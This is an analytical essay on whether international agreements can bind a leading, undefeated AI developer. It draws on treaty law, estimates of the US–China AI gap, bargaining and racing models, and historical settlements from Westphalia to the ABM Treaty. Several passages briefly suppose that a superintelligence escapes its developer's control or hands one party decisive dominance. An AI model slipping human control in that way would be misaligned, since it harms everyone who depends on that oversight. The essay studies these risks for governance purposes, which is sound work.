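# Whether International Agreements Can Bind a Dominant AI Developer That Has Not Been Defeated

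## What it means to bind a leading AI developer

In an international agreement on frontier AI, states promise to limit or supervise the development of the most capable AI systems. Researchers have drafted several such agreements since 2023. Every draft faces the same difficulty, which is that the state leading the field has the most to give up and no war or collapse has forced it to agree.

In a simple hypothetical case, state A is ahead in AI, state B is some months behind, and both sign a treaty that caps the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Two years later, A's engineers tell their government that a training run at ten times the cap would probably yield a system good enough at hacking and weapons design to settle A's rivalry with B. B might find out after a few months, and it would protest and perhaps raise tariffs. A's government weighs the tariffs and bad press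 against the advantage the system would bring, and concludes that it would be better off breaking the treaty.

Binding a party means making it keep a promise in this situation, when it would otherwise gain by breaking it. The engineers' briefing does not change A's legal duty, so legal duty alone cannot hold A back.

### Law without a police force

A treaty legally binds the states that join it, and on paper the rules for leaving are fairly strict. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the relevant rules from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how treaties work. Article 54 lets a state leave in the way the treaty itself provides, or with the consent of all the other parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Article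 62 lets a state cite changed circumstances as grounds for leaving only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. Finke thinks this article might apply if a country outside the agreement came within reach of more advanced AI than the members have. A's discovery that it could gain a lot by cheating does not obviously qualify.

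No world police force enforces these articles. Other states can respond to a breach with sanctions or take it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. Finke therefore assumes, pessimistically, that the great powers would face only minor material consequences for a breach and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which Finke calls uncertain. A government that expects AI to make it rich and safe without help from other states has less reason to care whether they trust it.

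### Signing, complying and staying

Asking whether an agreement can bind the leader runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the leader will sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States to join a far-reaching halt, and lists losing the American lead in AI among the downsides. A government that expects to do well without an agreement will ask what it gets in return for signing.

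Another question is whether the leader will comply once it has signed. Because compliance happens inside data centres, out of public view, a state can sign publicly and remain a member in good standing while it runs a secret project. State A is tempted to do this.

Binding a state also depends on whether it stays in the agreement, since it can keep every promise and then lawfully withdraw. Finke surveyed the exit rules of agreements ranging from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. The rules mostly set out how a single dissatisfied state may leave. States still dispute exits despite these rules. For example, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal.

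An answer to one of these questions can undermine the answer to another. Finke expects states to want a plausible way out of an AI agreement, because their views of the risks and benefits will change faster than in other fields, and warns that members are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. Barring withdrawal may therefore lead a state to break the treaty secretly instead of leaving openly. But if withdrawal is easy, the leader could sign, use the treaty to hold back its rivals, and leave when it is ready.

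### Compute and chips

Draft agreements that cap AI development usually do so by limiting training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model's outputs fit the data. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty times that limit. Its more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 (2025) is about five hundred times the limit.

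AI chips are processors built to do enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and frontier development takes thousands of chips of this class. Compute appeals to people who write treaties because the chips are expensive, specialised and come from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count them. But better algorithms and data keep getting more capability out of the same number of operations. A fixed cap on compute therefore slows progress without stopping it, and a country with better methods stays ahead under the cap.

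### Three kinds of dominant developer

A dominant developer is a state, or a company under its jurisdiction, whose lead in frontier AI is large enough that it expects to do well without an agreement. It is undefeated if war, exhaustion or economic collapse has not forced it to accept terms. Three different kinds of actor could fit this description.

When a leading state signs a treaty, no higher court or police force can make it comply. It can be bound only by other states, by its own politics, or by the way the agreement changes what it can do.

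A leading company cannot sign a treaty. A treaty can bind it only through the law of its own government, which has courts and police but may prefer to protect a national champion. Companies also have closer rivals than their countries do. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the standings in late November 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored in between. Hardware ownership also spreads power, since a company with the best model may still depend on chips that another company owns, but that ownership is concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's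 AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The last case is a future state or company whose lead nobody can reverse. The usual explanation of how this could happen involves AI that does AI research. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which such systems produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. If the loop runs fast enough, whoever starts it first may gain a permanent lead. It is unclear whether progress would go this way. But if it did, any threat to punish a breach later would be empty, because by then the others would have no means to carry it out. An agreement would have to take hold before that point, and the chance to get past it is what tempts state A in the example.

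### How large the American lead is

How far China is behind depends a good deal on whether one compares its best models, the models anyone can download, or chips.

Seven months is a reasonable central estimate of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In data that end in December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The lag measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. For instance, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025 with a score of 144.6, and OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 that April, with margins of error of a few points either way.

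Newer estimates are close to Finke's assumption of around seven months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Tom's Hardware reports an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between China's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could widen to nine. All these estimates may be slightly low because they are based on release dates, and American labs often keep their strongest models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this, though that figure is a personal guess.

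Some measures show a much smaller gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the distance between the top American and Chinese models has closed almost completely, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent. But a gap in scores is not a gap in time. On a test that good models have nearly maxed out, this month's model scores almost the same as one from last winter, and Stanford's report itself warns that progress is outpacing the tests. The estimates in months are therefore better evidence of who could overtake whom.

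Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that they have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, in data to May. This is compatible with the seven-month figure because it covers a later period and a different set of models. Alibaba offers some of its best models only through an online interface, while OpenAI and Google have released open-weight ones. The open-weight lag matters to treaty-writers because it measures how long the first developer has a capability before any state, signatory or not, can get something similar.

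The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this lag for hacking skills only. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The low end comes from short, specific tasks and the high end from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities and says the result does not predict whether open models will match the big jumps of spring 2026. A later joint test of Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes gives some reason for that caution. They found it the best open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

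The United States is far ahead of China in AI chips. Venkat Somala estimates in a September 2026 analysis, part of Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collection, that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Chinese labs can use more compute than domestic production provides, because they also rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset leaves out of its Chinese total. Even with rented chips included, the top US labs have roughly sixteen times as much compute as Chinese labs, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cited by ChinaTalk.

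A sixteenfold gap in compute has produced only a seven-month gap in models. IFP's explanation is that compute alone would give a lead of about thirteen months, but Chinese labs recover half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk admits that the evidence for how much compute and distillation each contribute is thin. Saif Khan, a Washington analyst cited in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, similarly says the gap could almost double without distillation.

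Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This estimate uses the past lag as a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the past lag can differ from the future one, because the time a follower needs to reach today's frontier depends on its chips, its talent and much else. If Chinese labs depend partly on American progress, they would slow down when American labs did. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow its labs' work and probably keep a lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue more generally, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, that the relevant gap is the one that would exist during a slowdown. Nobody has observed that gap, so six months is best treated as a guess about the pessimistic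 case.

### Dominance or near-balance

If the American lead amounts to dominance, the United States has little need of an agreement and China has little to threaten it with. If the two are nearly level, each can hurt the other by going back to racing, so both have something to fear from having no deal. Near-balance is therefore more favorable to a lasting agreement, but it makes the first step harder, because a follower that expects to catch up soon has a reason not to freeze its position now. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel that VOA reported after the US–China summit of September 2026 that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

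The leader's beliefs matter just as much, and they do not closely follow the benchmarks. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." He does not sound sure of winning. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how big a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer. The policies she looked at implied that a bigger lead is always better. She attributes this to anxiety about losing a race, fed by claims about Chinese talent, electricity and data that she finds mostly irrelevant to the frontier. By her account, a state could be dominant by every measure and still refuse limits because it fears the runner-up.

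Finke sees one advantage in a bigger gap. A leader who mainly wants to reduce the risks of AI could then care more about lifting the limits at the right moment and less about precedent and easy verification. This depends on the leader already having that motive, because a bigger gap would not create it.

On the late-2026 figures, the United States looks dominant in chips but only modestly ahead in models. The gap in models is less settled, because two recent measures could widen it. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them, and the US government has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms. If these measures work and IFP's estimate is about right, an agreement that the United States and China signed when the gap was seven months would still have to hold when it reached thirteen months.

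## Why a promise by the stronger side may not hold

Political scientists who study war have a well-developed account of why bargains fail when power shifts from one side to the other, as it would if the American lead kept growing.

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would almost always prefer some division of the stakes to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found two convincing reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. They may bluff about their strength and resolve, which leads each to misjudge what the other will accept. Or they may see a deal that suits both but be unable to trust each other to keep it. This second problem, called a commitment problem, can arise even when each government understands the other's motives perfectly.

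### Promises that expire when power shifts

Suppose two evenly matched states dispute something worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. Each state can expect 40 a year from fighting (half of 80), so any split that gives both more than 40 is better than war.

Suppose one of the states is rising, and next year its chance of winning a war will go from 50% to 80%. It could then expect 64 a year from a war, so it will demand 64 and leave its rival 36. The rival can still get 40 a year by fighting today. The rising state would gladly promise it 45 a year to prevent that, but both know that the rising state will want to renegotiate once it is stronger and that nobody will be able to stop it, so the rival fights. Even if the rising state handed over the whole 100 this year, the rival would be 60 better off once than if it fought and 4 worse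 off every year after, so it would still prefer to fight if it looks more than fifteen years ahead.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could win by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the stakes after each side gets what it could win by force now. In the example, the increase is 24 (from 40 to 64) and the surplus is 20, so there is war. If the rising state's chance of winning rose to only 70%, the increase would be 16 and peace would hold. For patient states in this simple case, the condition is Δ(1 − L) > L, where Δ is the change in the chance of winning and L is the share of the stakes that war destroys. The same total shift might never meet the condition if it were spread over enough years.

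Fearon uses the example of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but Fearon thinks such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", because a stronger Russia would have pushed harder whatever it had promised. He claims only that this made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

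A dominant AI developer whose lead is growing is in Russia's position. It may sincerely want a deal and still fail to get one because others have little reason to trust its promises. Delaney applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* He thinks a country that developed it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that no outside power could then hold it to its earlier promises. A reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance of such an advantage is below 10%, because even superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear retaliation reliably. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that AI gives a decisive military advantage only if the jump in capability is very sudden, because otherwise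 rivals would keep pace or step in.

Rivals are unlikely to be sure about any of this, which may make war less likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if it got such an advantage. It finds this hard when adversaries are confident that the advantage is coming and that the United States would abuse it. It argues that they would more realistically be unsure, and that imperfect reassurance might then be enough to stop them from attacking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that governments would start a preventive war, because they have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. The formula therefore probably overstates the danger of war over AI. But a follower that distrusts the leader can still make an agreement fail by refusing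 to freeze its own programme.

Fearon points out that a rising state can have an interest in giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because this may spare it an attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by letting their rivals make compensating gains. So a dominant AI developer may want to be bound by an agreement, provided the agreement takes away some of its power to cheat.

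### When repeated dealings are enough

Most promises between states last without anyone giving up power, because both sides expect to keep benefiting from them. A simple repeated game shows when this works. Its numbers are illustrative values on an arbitrary scale, not measurements of a real state.

A party gets c in each period it complies. If it breaches, it gets a larger amount d for one period, after which the deal collapses and it gets its outside option p, what it can expect without an agreement, in every later period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the party puts on the next period compared with this one.

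Complying forever is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Breaching is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

Let c = 3 and d = 5. A party with a poor outside option, p = 1, complies if δ is at least 0.5, meaning it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. A stronger party, with p = 2.5, gains the same amount from cheating but complies only if δ is at least 0.8. With p = 3.2, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.1, which is impossible to meet because δ cannot exceed 1, however patient the party is. This party prefers no deal to this one, so it will not sign, or will leave when it can.

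The three parties differ only in how well they would do without the agreement. An undefeated leader would do better without it than an exhausted one, so it is harder to bind, even if both are equally honest. A negotiator could use side payments to make keeping the agreement more attractive (raising c), or sanctions to make leaving it less attractive (lowering p). A leader that expects to decline would do worse without the agreement than its present strength suggests, so it has more reason to restrain itself.

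The cost of guarding an agreement also belongs in c, and it can be large enough to matter. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower expected deterrence of the Soviet Union to work but feared that paying for it indefinitely might push the United States into war or dictatorship. Eisenhower wrote that the country might then have to consider starting the war itself at the best moment. An AI agreement that required its members to stay constantly ready to race again would put similar pressure on them.

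### A breach that could end the contest

The repeated game assumes that the cheated party can still retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day for the rest of their lives doesn't help, because the one who gets shot can't punish the other.

To put this into the numbers, suppose that a party which breaks the agreement and races has a probability q of winning the whole contest. If it wins, it gets W in every period from then on. If it fails, the deal collapses and it gets p. Leaving out the small one-off gain d, racing is worth qW + (1 − q)p per period and complying is worth c. The party complies if

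q ≤ (c − p)/(W − p).

Patience no longer appears in the formula, because the prize lasts as long as the peace does. With c = 3, p = 1 and W = 10, the limit is 0.22, so the party races if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 22%. For the stronger party, with p = 2.5, the limit is 0.07. It has so little to lose that a chance of about 7% is enough to tempt it, and as the leader it probably also has the better chance of winning.

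An agreement can change q more directly than it can change the other variables. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar model, in which the most stable agreement is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning. A long breakout time, the time a cheater needs to get an irreversible advantage, keeps that addition small, while secrecy makes it larger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide new capabilities for a while, as American labs already do, because a cheater can build up a bigger lead before its rival responds.

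### What a shared catastrophe changes

So far, W has not included any risk from winning. Many AI researchers think the winner could lose control of what it built, with disastrous results for everyone, including itself. Suppose success carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe valued at −60 per period. The value of success then falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, which only equals what the party gets by complying, so racing offers no gain at any q. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, W is still 8.6 and the limit on q rises only from 0.22 to 0.26.

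| Chance that success ends in catastrophe | W | Party with p = 1 races if q is above | Party with p = 2.5 races if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 2% | 8.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 6.5 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 3 | never | never |

For the stronger party, fear of catastrophe does very little until the risk gets close to the level at which it settles the matter.

People who expect a shared catastrophe therefore think self-interest can hold the leader to an agreement. The boldest version of this argument is in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that a government that understood superintelligence would have no incentive to rush ahead, and would help enforce a ban out of fear for its survival. It concedes that a reckless state might rush ahead if it saw a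 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but holds that the real odds are much worse.

Restraint can also make sense at less extreme odds. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a slower, fixed pace. Whenever the more advanced system is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, only pacing is stable: the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. An agreement would matter most here, since it could move both sides from racing to pacing. The model is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to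 the United States and China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) directly models two states choosing whether to race or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. When the two states are nearly level, the fear of being overtaken tends to produce a race. When one is well ahead, it may pause on its own while the laggard keeps racing for a small chance of overtaking it. This is the opposite of the result in the repeated game, where a stronger party was harder to bind. Both results can be right, because a leader may race to win a prize or to avoid losing. A big lead makes the prize easier to win, but it also reduces the pressure to take risks out of fear of losing. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban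 on superintelligence until it is safe.

### If the rival would race anyway

All of this assumes that a party avoids the catastrophe by complying. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) drops that assumption and gets the opposite result.

In the running example, suppose that if a state holds back, its rival will certainly build the system, with the same 10% chance of catastrophe, and the state that held back will gain nothing. Holding back is then worth 0.1 × (−60) = −6 and racing to certain success is worth 3, a difference of 9. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, holding back is worth −60 and racing −51, and the difference is still 9. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which states race even though they expect to lose by it, and shows that this range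 widens as the catastrophe gets worse. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state preserves the peace by not striking first, so the prospect of a worse war makes it more cautious.

The cancellation occurs only if somebody will build the system whatever the other side does. Tan says his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race starts, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. The two camps therefore disagree largely about whether one side's restraint would stop the other.

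Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers being at China's mercy as bad as losing control. So it races, despite believing that this could end humanity. To remove this reason for racing, an agreement would have to bring the 20% below 10%.

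They argue that the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The threshold is this low because they value racing alone at only 2. A government that valued it at 9 would need to be at least 50% confident that the other state would hold back.

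Tan's assumption fits a dominant developer less well than a follower. Chinese progress seems to depend partly on American models, so the most dangerous systems would probably arrive later if American labs held back. The leader's restraint would then provide some safety, and the catastrophe would still matter to its decision. China's restraint would do much less to delay an American system. If so, the argument from shared catastrophe has more force in Washington than in Beijing, provided that Washington believes in the danger.

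### Leaders who disagree about the risk

That proviso is the weakest part of the argument. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments act on the risk they perceive, and cite data from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. If experts are this divided, a government that wants to race can easily find some who will reassure it.

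Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, but much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which reflect the views of people who do not make the decision. Some decision-makers have also shifted towards caution. Fudenberg and Koh note that when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower frontier development in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support. But in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire human-level AI first.

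*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that a coalition of worried powers could threaten any government that remained unconvinced. This might work against a small state, but if the unconvinced government is the dominant developer, the coalition is the weaker side. The page also points out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build them in defiance of international law, and with superintelligence, the dangerous step is building it.

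Taking the risk seriously does not guarantee restraint either. Tan describes a "saviour premium", the extra value of being first for a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% for its own system and 15% for its rival's, being first is worth an extra 0.10 × 60 = 6 on the scale used above. The worse the government thinks a catastrophe would be, the larger the premium. An American government that feared careless Chinese development could use the danger as its main argument for racing.

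Leaders' interests may also differ from their country's. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would help the faction stay in office. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence could also dominate their own country. They offer this as a reason for a democracy not to race, but the prospect could appeal to the people who would be in control.

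Even a leader who is afraid today may later stop being afraid. Fudenberg and Koh find that steady progress in safety favours pacing, partly because it shortens the wait. A sudden breakthrough could have the opposite effect. If the stronger party in the table became convinced that the risk had dropped from 10% to 2%, a one-in-twelve chance of winning would be enough for it to break the agreement.

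## Settlements between exhausted or evenly matched powers

A leader that no longer fears the other parties is hard to hold to a promise. This problem did not arise in many famous settlements, because the parties had just exhausted each other or were so evenly matched that each could punish the other for a breach. A balance-of-power settlement is an agreement that lasts because each side could resume the contest and inflict harm the other fears.

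### How a balance holds

Suppose state X owns a province worth 10 that its neighbour Y wants to take. Y has an even chance of winning a war for it, but its treasury is empty and its army is worn out, so the war would do it harm worth 6. Y's expected gain from the war is only 5, so it signs a treaty that leaves the province with X.

Ten years later Y has recovered, and the same war would cost it only 4, so breaking the treaty now has an expected profit of 1. But if a third state wants to keep the province out of Y's hands for its own reasons and would fight on X's side, Y's chance of winning might fall to 30%, and Y would again expect to lose 1. If no third state cares and X has let its army decay, Y's chance might rise to 90% and its expected profit to 5.

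Exhaustion affects only how hard fighting would be to bear, and it wears off. X's ability to fight back and the third state's interest can last much longer if someone maintains them.

### Westphalia, 1648

The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War, which killed an estimated five to eight million people. Most of the fighting was in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of several hundred mostly German territories under an elected emperor. By 1648 every party was short of money and men, though France and Sweden had the upper hand and gained territory. The emperor gave up his attempt to restore Catholic control of church lands and accepted rules that protected both Protestants and Catholics.

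The Holy Roman Emperor signed one treaty with Sweden and another with France, and both contained a mutual guarantee. As the Library of Congress (2017) recounts, all parties had to defend every article "against anyone, without distinction of religion", and the terms became permanent law of the Empire. A wronged party first had to seek a friendly settlement or go to court. If neither had resolved the dispute after three years, all the other parties had to help the wronged party by force.

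The guarantee did little against strong states. France was one of the guarantors, yet from 1679 Louis XIV used vague clauses in the treaties to claim one border territory after another, and in 1681 his troops took Strasbourg. The emperor was fighting the Ottomans, and in 1684 he accepted a truce that left France holding the land it had taken. A coalition later fought Louis for nine years and recovered much of that land, but not Strasbourg. In 1757 France and Sweden invoked the guarantee against Prussia, which had invaded Saxony. Prussia beat a French and imperial army at Rossbach and ended the war with its own territory intact.

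The settlement worked much better among the Empire's smaller members. It governed the Empire's political relations for more than 150 years, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Peace Treaties of Westphalia (October 14/24, 1648)*. These members were subject to two supreme courts, and a minor prince who defied the judges risked having a neighbour send troops onto his land.

Students of international relations often treat the Peace of 1648 as the birth of Europe's system of states, a view that *The non-Westphalian peace* (Oxford University Press, 2014) calls a commonplace. Osiander's *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001) argues that this history is largely imaginary and blames a later fixation on sovereignty. The German princes remained under imperial law after 1648 and could not lawfully ally against the emperor or the Empire. The Peace also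 left France and Spain at war until 1659.

Shine (2016), in *Treaties and Turning Points*, traces the myth to a 1948 article by Leo Gross, published soon after the founding of the United Nations. Schmidt (2011), in *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, finds that writers began to use "Westphalian system" as shorthand for sovereignty, territory and non-intervention only in the late 1960s. Earlier writers had interpreted the Peace in various ways, including as the beginning of collective security.

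The guarantee may still have mattered to diplomats. Milton (2020), in *The Mutual Guarantee of the Peace of Westphalia*, studies its effect on European diplomacy until the late eighteenth century, including how shifts in power changed the guarantee's content. But if Osiander is broadly right, Westphalia is a poor precedent for binding a superpower, because the part that lasted best applied to small states subject to higher courts.

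### Utrecht, 1713

The War of the Spanish Succession began after Louis XIV's grandson inherited Spain as Philip V. Other governments feared that one man might eventually rule both France and Spain. By 1713 France was close to bankruptcy, and Britain and the Dutch Republic were tired of paying for the war. Under the peace settlement, Philip kept Spain and gave up his claim to the French throne. Spain lost its lands in Italy and the southern Netherlands, most of them to Austria.

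Philip's renunciation was the central promise, but its legal standing was doubtful. During the talks the French foreign minister, Torcy, told the British that French law would treat it as void. The British minister Henry St John, relying on force more than on law, replied that the powers guaranteeing the treaty could support whoever gained by the renunciation.

Spain recovered quickly and seized Sardinia in 1717 and Sicily in 1718. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, a British fleet responded by capturing or destroying fourteen Spanish ships off Sicily in August 1718, and the next year British troops landed in north-western Spain and a French army took San Sebastián. Spain gave up both islands in 1720.

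France fought a French-born king to defend a settlement that its enemies had wanted, and its regent, the Duke of Orléans, had a personal reason to do so. He governed for Louis XV, who was a small child, and was next in line to the throne only if Philip's renunciation under the treaty held.

Britain and France later lost interest in parts of the settlement. In 1734 a Spanish army took Naples and Sicily from Austria with France as its ally, and Britain stayed out. The promise to keep the French and Spanish crowns separate held, though it had become less tempting to break because Louis XV had a son by then.

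### Vienna, 1815

France was a defeated power at the Vienna settlement. After Napoleon's brief return, the victors reduced France to roughly its 1790 borders, charged it 700 million francs and stationed about 150,000 troops there until 1818. Britain was among the victors and had the strongest navy and the best credit in Europe. John Ikenberry's book *After Victory*, which Roland reviewed for *American Diplomacy*, treats Britain as a dominant power that restrained itself in return for the other powers' commitment to settle disputes by conference.

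The settlement bound France more tightly than Britain. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed that each would supply 60,000 men if France attacked again, so France faced a specific punishment from armies that had just beaten it. Britain faced no similar threat, and its negotiators had kept maritime rights, where a limit would have hurt Britain most, off the agenda. Britain stopped supporting the other powers' congresses in the early 1820s because it had come to dislike their readiness to suppress revolutions, and it suffered no real penalty.

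The threat of renewed war was a major reason the continental powers reached a settlement. Russia wanted most of Poland and Prussia wanted all of Saxony. In January 1815 Britain and Austria secretly agreed to resist them alongside France, which had been defeated but could still fight. Each of the three promised 150,000 men, and within weeks Prussia settled for about two-fifths of Saxony.

This balance lasted until Prussia grew too strong for it. In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks and abolished the German Confederation, the league of German states that the Vienna powers had created. The rules of 1815 were still in place, but no outside power strong enough to enforce them wanted to. Russia had sent an army to rescue the Austrian monarchy in 1849, but it resented Austria's conduct in the Crimean War and did not intervene again.

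### The accords of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union had not fought each other, and neither was exhausted, though the Vietnam War strained the American budget. The Soviet Union had spent the 1960s catching up in long-range missiles. By 1972 each country could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

That May, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). An interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited each side's defences against incoming missiles to two sites with 100 interceptors each. In 1974 the two countries cut this to one site each.

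A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles would have less to fear from starting a war, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. By giving up defences, the two rivals both stayed open to retaliation and had less reason to pursue an arms race. Earlier peacemakers had also tried to balance power by arranging territory, but here the parties wrote the balance into the treaty's limits. The agreement therefore protected the threat of retaliation that enforced it.

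The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the rules did not allow one. American satellites found it in 1983. The United States said it could not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

### The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

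The ABM Treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar clause. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia's economy was about 3% the size of America's at market exchange rates. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia's main formal response was to renounce START II, which would have banned multi-warhead land-based missiles but had never entered into force. Three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, Putin and Bush had signed a new treaty to cut warheads.

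Russia could still have destroyed the United States with its remaining nuclear weapons. But no one would have believed a threat to start a nuclear war over a lawful withdrawal from a treaty. The believable punishment was an arms race, which Russia could not afford.

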